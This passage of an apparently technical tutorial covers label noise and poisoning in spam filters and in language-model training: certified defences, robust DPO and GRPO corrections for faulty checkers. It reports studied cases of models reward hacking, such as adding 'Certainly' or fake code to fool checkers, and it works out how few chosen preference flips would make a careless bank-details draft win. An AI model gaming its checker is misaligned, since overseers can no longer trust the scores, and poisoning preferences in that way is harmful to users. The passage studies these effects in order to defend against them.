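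Staff can also look where errors are likely, for instance at votes from new accounts. If such a rule flags 1,000 messages, including 40 of the 50 flips, then 100 checks among the flagged messages have less than a 2% chance of missing all 40. The other 100 checks should stay random, because they provide the estimate of the flip rates. In a stratified or risk-based sample, the provider has to weight each group by its size, or the groups that staff checked most will distort the estimate.

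### How well software finds wrong labels

Automatic detectors rank labels by how suspicious they look, usually using the predictions of a network trained on those labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors. They used each one to select as many labels for review as there were wrong labels, assumed reviewers would correct every error in the selection, and measured the share of wrong labels that remained.

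No detector was best everywhere, but one was near the top in all 17 settings. It averages the network's predicted probabilities over all training epochs and measures how far the labelled class trails its strongest rival. The table compares it with the loss at the last epoch, which is the criterion behind Co-Teaching, and with random checking. It gives the percentage of wrong labels missed:

| Data and noise | Random checking | Loss at the last epoch | Averaged predictions |
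|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 80 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair flips | 80 | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors, majority vote (9%) | 91 | 33.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors, worst set (40%) | 60 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, real errors (38%) | 62 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, real errors (19%) | 81 | 43.8 | 35.1 |

If the provider's 2,000 errors were as easy to find as symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 2,000 reviews would leave about 140 of them. If they were as hard to find as those in Clothing1M, about 570 would remain. Checking at random would leave 1,600. Scoring each label with a network that had not trained on it usually made detection worse, except where the networks had memorised many labels.

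Labels that an attacker chose to flip are a harder case, and the benchmark does not include them. One warning sign is that most detectors did no better than chance on a class in Pickler and colleagues' Clothing1M data that has 1,185 wrong labels and 149 right ones. In a poisoned group, the wrong labels can look normal to the network, as they did early in training under BadLabel.

Automatically changing the flagged labels would be worse than doing nothing. In the campaign of 990 spam messages with 496 flipped labels, the detector flags the 494 correct labels, so software that changes them would leave all 990 messages mislabelled. A person who reads the flagged messages would notice hundreds of near-identical spam messages with correct labels, which is a strong sign of an attack.

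### Randomised smoothing over labels

Certified defences make no assumption about which labels are wrong. They attach a number $r$ to each prediction and guarantee that changing up to $r$ training labels would not change the prediction. If at most $r$ labels are wrong, clean labels would therefore have produced the same prediction, though it may still be incorrect.

In randomised smoothing, the provider imagines flipping every training label at random with probability $q$, training a filter, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote of these filters. Changing $r$ labels only slightly changes the distribution of the randomly flipped collections, so it cannot overturn a lopsided vote. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the prediction is safe for

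$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

where $p$ is the winner's share of the vote. With $q = 0.3$, a share of 99% guarantees 4 flips and a share of 99.9999% guarantees 18. A tighter calculation roughly doubles these numbers.

Nobody could train enough filters to measure such extreme shares directly. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear least-squares classifier, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and bound the vote mathematically. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but it restricts the method to linear classifiers on features obtained without using the poisoned labels.

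One test of the smoothed classifier used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker who could choose up to 23 label flips separately for each test image reversed more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's predictions. The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to be right on 81.3% of the test images against any such attack. On CIFAR-10, it was guaranteed to be right on half the test images against up to 175 label flips. Smoothing can lower accuracy on clean data, for example from 99.1% to 94.5% when telling handwritten ones from sevens.

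### Partition-and-vote training

A simpler defence divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each example to a part without using its label, so a flipped label affects only one part and changes at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so a prediction with $n_1$ votes against $n_2$ for the runner-up withstands about $(n_1-n_2)/2$ flips. If 80 of 100 filters classify a message as spam and 20 classify it as legitimate, changing the result takes at least 30 flips.

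Each classifier sees few labels, so Levine and Feizi first learn features from all the images without labels. The last column of the table gives the number of flips at which half the test images are still certain to be classified correctly:

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
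| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |

More parts give stronger guarantees for a small loss of accuracy, but a guarantee with $k$ parts can never cover more than $k/2$ flips. The provider has only 10,000 messages, so splitting them into 100 parts would leave 100 messages in each and guarantee robustness to at most 50 flips. The basic theorem also assumes that no message appears twice, which spam campaigns violate.

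The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that one flip can change a classifier's vote. Suppose the provider spreads the campaign of 990 messages evenly over 90 parts, so that each contains 11. A poisoner then has to flip 6 labels to change one vote, and needs to change 46 votes, which takes 276 flips. The guarantee covers only 45. But fooling a single filter trained on the whole collection would take 496 flips, so partitioning has made the campaign easier to hide.

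Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found the same pattern in real classifiers. They calculated how many flips the classifier trained on each part can withstand, then found the fewest flips that could overturn the vote. With one kind of classifier on CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so the CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392. A single classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some guaranteed accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

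Their calculation treats a very wide neural network as a weighted vote of the training labels, in which examples more similar to the input count more. The most damaging attack flips the labels with the largest weights until the result changes. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and its error shrinks as the width grows. The single classifier also needs strong regularisation, which can reduce accuracy on clean data.

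### Certificates from random subsamples

The provider can also use bagging, which trains many filters on small random samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose each filter sees 100 random messages and a poisoner has flipped 50 of the 10,000 labels. The probability that a filter sees no flipped labels is $0.995^{100}$, or 61%. The poisoner can influence at most 39% of the filters, so the flipped labels cannot change a prediction with more than 89% of the vote.

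Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine this sampling with random noise on the inputs, the labels or both. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. They use one to bound how far a given attack can move the distribution of random training sets, then check whether any shift of that size could overturn the vote. The attack may change labels, alter training inputs by a limited amount, and alter the message the filter is about to classify. Earlier methods required a separate proof for each new combination.

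Adding label noise improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea explain that the label is the only information about the class, so corrupting it is especially destructive. On the task of telling ones from sevens, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the guarantee to attacks on 3.5% of the training data. The method requires training thousands of models (10,000 for the MNIST experiments), and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

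All these guarantees cover small attacks. Levine and Feizi's 392 flips are 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The provider needs to check about 375 random labels and find no errors to be 95% confident that no more than 0.8% of its labels are wrong. If the audit finds 30% of the spam mislabelled, none of these guarantees applies.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine against a simulated poisoner. In each round, the poisoner finds the training examples that most influence the boundary between the classes and flips the labels of a random few of them. The support vector machine then adjusts its boundary to fit the changed labels. This is meant to make the boundary depend less on any single label.

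One test of FLORAL used film reviews, with features from the language model RoBERTa, and flipped the labels that most influenced that model. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy and RoBERTa itself about 78%. An ordinary support vector machine on the same features reached 85.7%, so most of FLORAL's gain over RoBERTa came from the choice of classifier. On clean labels all three reached about 91%. FLORAL's advantage over the ordinary support vector machine was larger on an artificial dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, where FLORAL finished at 76.8% and the support vector machine at 71.7%.

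Bal and colleagues find that FLORAL, their adversarial training defence, undoes 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels. They also prove that training converges when it starts close enough to a solution, but they do not guarantee accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues class adversarial training with the heuristic defences, which have often failed against attackers who know the defence. FLORAL may still be useful when the poisoner has flipped far more labels than a certificate can cover.

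### Matching the evidence to a method

| Evidence from the audit | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Flip rates are about equal, and errors spread evenly | Train on the noisy labels, with pretrained features or early stopping to limit memorisation |
| Flip rates differ, errors spread evenly, and the estimate from noisy labels agrees | Forward correction or a corrected cut-off, using the audited rates |
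| Audited rates are well below the estimated ones | Ignore the estimate and correct only for the audited rates |
| Errors cluster in a few kinds of message | Relabel those kinds by hand and repeat the audit; do not apply one matrix to the whole class |
| Errors cluster in a few accounts | Discard those accounts' labels, or use labeller-aware training |
| Rates vary with content, with no obvious culprit | Estimate the rates as functions of content from a larger audit, or train on the noisy labels with pretrained features |
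| Few or no errors, but a poisoner has a motive | Partition-and-vote training or smoothing, with a guarantee larger than the number of errors the audit leaves possible |
| Chosen flips in many groups, above a few percent of all labels | Collect new labels; until then, FLORAL or Robust DivideMix may limit the damage, without a guarantee |

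## Flipped preferences and unreliable rewards in training language models

Loss correction also applies to judgements of a language model's answers. Developers train on two main kinds of judgement. In preference data, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker passes or fails each answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or by running tests on a program. Both kinds contain mistakes, and researchers have adapted the unbiased estimator of Natarajan and colleagues to each.

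### From two classes to two answers

Suppose the email provider trains a language model to draft replies to customers, and staff compare pairs of drafts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats each comparison as a two-class problem, where the class is whichever draft, A or B, is better. The language model itself supplies the probability that A is better:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]\right).$$

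Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the model writes draft A, $\pi_0(A)$ is the same probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ is a constant the provider sets. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is $\ell_A = -\ln q$ if staff preferred A and $\ell_B = -\ln(1-q)$ if they preferred B, so training lowers the loss by making the model more likely to write the drafts staff preferred.

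The names A and B carry no meaning. If the provider assigns them at random, a preference for A is as likely to flip as a preference for B, so both flip rates equal a single number $\varepsilon$. Putting $\rho_+ = \rho_- = \varepsilon$ into the two-class formula gives the corrected loss for a recorded preference for A:

$$c_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

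Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call training with this loss robust DPO and compare it with conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing that treats every recorded preference as only probably right. Its loss, $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\ell_B$, adds the loss on the opposite label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it.

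The first three number columns below are for a model that gives A an 80% chance of being better, with 20% of preferences flipped. The last column is for a pair where staff would prefer A 90% of the time if they made no mistakes.

| Method | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B | Average loss if A really is better | Preference for A that training aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 74% |
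| Conservative DPO | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 64% |
| Robust DPO | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 | 90% |

Only robust DPO reproduces the clean loss of 0.22. In the last column, the flips reduce the recorded preference for A to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 74\%$, which is what ordinary DPO learns. Smoothing moves the preference further toward 50%, to $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.74 = 64\%$.

Every label, including a wrong one, pushes the model harder in robust DPO than in ordinary DPO. For the model at 80%, a correct label pushes the prediction towards A with strength 0.53 and a flipped label pushes it away with strength 1.13, compared with 0.20 and 0.80 in ordinary DPO. The average push in robust DPO is $0.8 \times 0.53 - 0.2 \times 1.13 = 0.20$, the same as with clean labels. In ordinary DPO the average is zero, so the model stops learning at 80%.

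### How well robust DPO works, and choosing the flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan tested the methods on film reviews. They trained a small language model, GPT-2 large, to continue reviews in a positive tone, took the true preferences from a sentiment classifier, and flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

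Smoothing did help in a two-stage method that first trains a separate reward model on the preferences. The scores were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. All these tests fit the theory's assumptions, because the flips were random and the experimenters kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. On real human preferences about chatbot answers, where nobody knows the flip rate, robust DPO still did best, but by a smaller margin. It improved a Llama-2 model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

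*ROPO* (2024) points out that robust DPO's guarantee holds only when $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate, and proves that conservative DPO is not noise-tolerant. In the example, a provider who underestimates the flip rate as 10% instead of 20% trains the model towards $(0.74 - 0.1)/0.8 = 80\%$, which is still better than ignoring the noise. A provider who overestimates it as 30% gets $(0.74 - 0.3)/0.4 = 110\%$, which is impossible, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes certain of A.

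Preference labels alone do not determine $\varepsilon$, because real disagreement among staff looks the same as mistakes, just as real ambiguity in the mail looks the same as wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the chatbot data by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out preferences.

### Correcting a reward

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, had already applied the estimator to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Their confusion matrix $C$ is a transition matrix whose classes are levels of reward. They replace the column $R$ of possible rewards with surrogate rewards

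$$\hat R = C^{-1}R,$$

which is backward correction with rewards in place of losses.

Suppose a checker fails 30% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The surrogate reward is then $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ for a pass and $-0.1/0.6 = -0.17$ for a fail. A correct answer receives $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.17 = 0$.

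Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best behaviour with surrogate rewards. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$, which is again 2.8 in the example. To estimate $C$, they observe the reward for the same action in the same situation many times, infer the true reward from these observations, and count the errors. On five Atari games, their method raised average scores by 84.6% with 10% of rewards wrong and by 80.8% with 30% wrong. They assume that the flip rates are the same in every situation.

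### Why comparing answers in groups cancels the correction

RLVR commonly uses GRPO. The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, removes the correction. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their normalised rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The surrogate rewards are 1.5, 1.5, −0.17 and −0.17, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so they normalise to the same values. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the correct rewards would have had. Dr. GRPO is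 a variant that skips the division, so there the correction makes every update 1.67 times as large, much like a higher learning rate.

The rest of the training objective determines whether this extra strength matters. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with class-conditional checker errors, where the checker fails a share $\rho_+$ of correct answers and passes a share $\rho_-$ of wrong ones. They find that the model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly, if $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$ is positive, and that its accuracy falls to zero if this quantity is negative.

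Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, a weakened reward lowers final accuracy, however long training lasts. Correction restores the balance between the reward and the penalty.

The correction was tested with two reward models that judge school mathematics answers. One rejected 32.4% of correct answers and accepted 21.6% of wrong ones, and the other rejected 39.2% and accepted 2.0%. Correction raised the accuracy of a small Llama model trained with the second reward model from 52.5% to 59.2%. Other gains on mathematics were between two and five percentage points, and gains on programming tasks were at most 1.5 points.

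The smaller gains may be partly chance. El Mansouri and colleagues argue that the correction has no effect under ordinary normalisation, but when they ran it that way, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose slightly with the other. They also measured the flip rates on wrong answers made by altering correct ones, and a checker may accept a model's own mistakes at a different rate.

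### Random checker errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and corrupted the test results at random. When they inverted all the results for 20% of the groups, the late-training score stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890, though the 95% interval for the drop extends to 2.9 points. At 30%, the score dropped by about two points.

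Inverting the rewards for a whole group of answers exactly reverses every comparison in that group and leaves other groups untouched, so the signal keeps its direction on average. Errors that affect individual answers also distort comparisons within a group. In a few runs with a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were inverted and 0.864 when single answers were, compared with 0.900 without errors.

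Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so it received several independent labels for the same problem and the mistakes averaged out. Real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such persistent errors in a test suite that programmers actually use. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the best score dropped to 0.704, and the judge's ratings kept rising while the true score fell.

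### Errors that depend on the answer

Class-conditional noise is rarely a plausible model of a checker's errors. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and it will do so every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

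Wrong answer keys can be particularly harmful in training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the keys for 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers that a model of the same kind had given. They first removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong keys in an earlier dataset that were actually correct. The presence of those correct keys helps explain why earlier work had found training on wrong keys almost harmless. Training on the wrong keys led to accuracy nine points lower on a standard test than training on clean keys.

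Zhu and Kang found that when half the answer keys were wrong, forward correction for checker errors did no better than plain GRPO. When a question's key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a mistake the model is likely to make. For that question, $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$ is negative even if the average over all questions is positive, much as in the hidden spam campaigns.

The model can also change the flip rates as it trains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using checkers with built-in faults. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that failed correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

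Faults that passed wrong answers did more damage. When the checker passed any answer close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and the model stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues also made the checker pass any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker.

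A language model writes the answers it trains on, whereas a spam filter does not decide which messages arrive. The model can therefore shift to writing only answers that the checker gets wrong, so a low error rate at the start of training gives little protection against errors later.

Correcting for average flip rates does not help either. Suppose 30% of correct answers are marked wrong and, on average, 10% of wrong answers are marked right. Before correction, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average, while a wrong answer with the magic word always earns 1. After correction, the correct answer earns 1 on average and the wrong one earns 1.5. With pass-or-fail rewards, a single pair of rates stretches and shifts all rewards alike, so the correction cannot change which answer earns more.

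Models learn to exploit some persistent reward errors but not others. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the model did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. A word that triggered a pass only half the time also went unexploited. But in another study, 94% of a model's answers became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to accept it.

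Rechecking some of the checker's verdicts helps if developers keep doing it during training, because a checker may miss more wrong answers as the model improves. One checker in the survey caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In the arithmetic experiments, when a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept using the magic word.

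### Random and selected preference flips

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so a poisoner who flips preferences is in much the same position as one who flips spam labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that if a model's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, flipping one preference changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. If $q$ is the probability the model currently gives to A being preferred, the label A pushes the model towards A with strength $1-q$, and the label B pushes it towards B with strength $q$. Since $(1-q) + q = 1$, the flip always changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features.

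The effects of random flips therefore add up to a predictable total, a share $\varepsilon$ of the effect of flipping every preference, and robust DPO subtracts exactly this total on average. If the flips are selected rather than random, their total effect can be quite different, and the correction then subtracts the wrong amount.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with selected flips, the parameters of ordinary DPO ended at a distance of about 30.7 from those of its clean solution. The attack moved the model substantially, but the distance doesn't show how its answers changed. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attacks that add comparisons instead of flipping existing ones, and leaves flips to future work.

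The share of data that must be flipped to erase a preference can vary widely. Suppose that 400 of the provider's 10,000 comparisons concern customers who ask to change their bank details, and that staff always prefer the draft that first verifies the customer's identity. If 40% of all preferences flip at random, about 240 of the 400 still favour the careful draft, and robust DPO can recover the full preference. Random flips would have to reach half of the data, or 5,000 comparisons, to erase it.

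A poisoner who chooses which preferences to flip needs only 201 of the 400 comparisons, or 2% of the data, to make the careless draft win most of them. Robust DPO still favours the careless draft even when it uses the true overall flip rate of 2%. As in the mailbox example, accidental noise reduces the number of flips the poisoner needs. If 20% of preferences have already flipped by accident, 121 selected flips are enough, or 1.2% of the data. These figures assume that the model treats the 400 comparisons alike.
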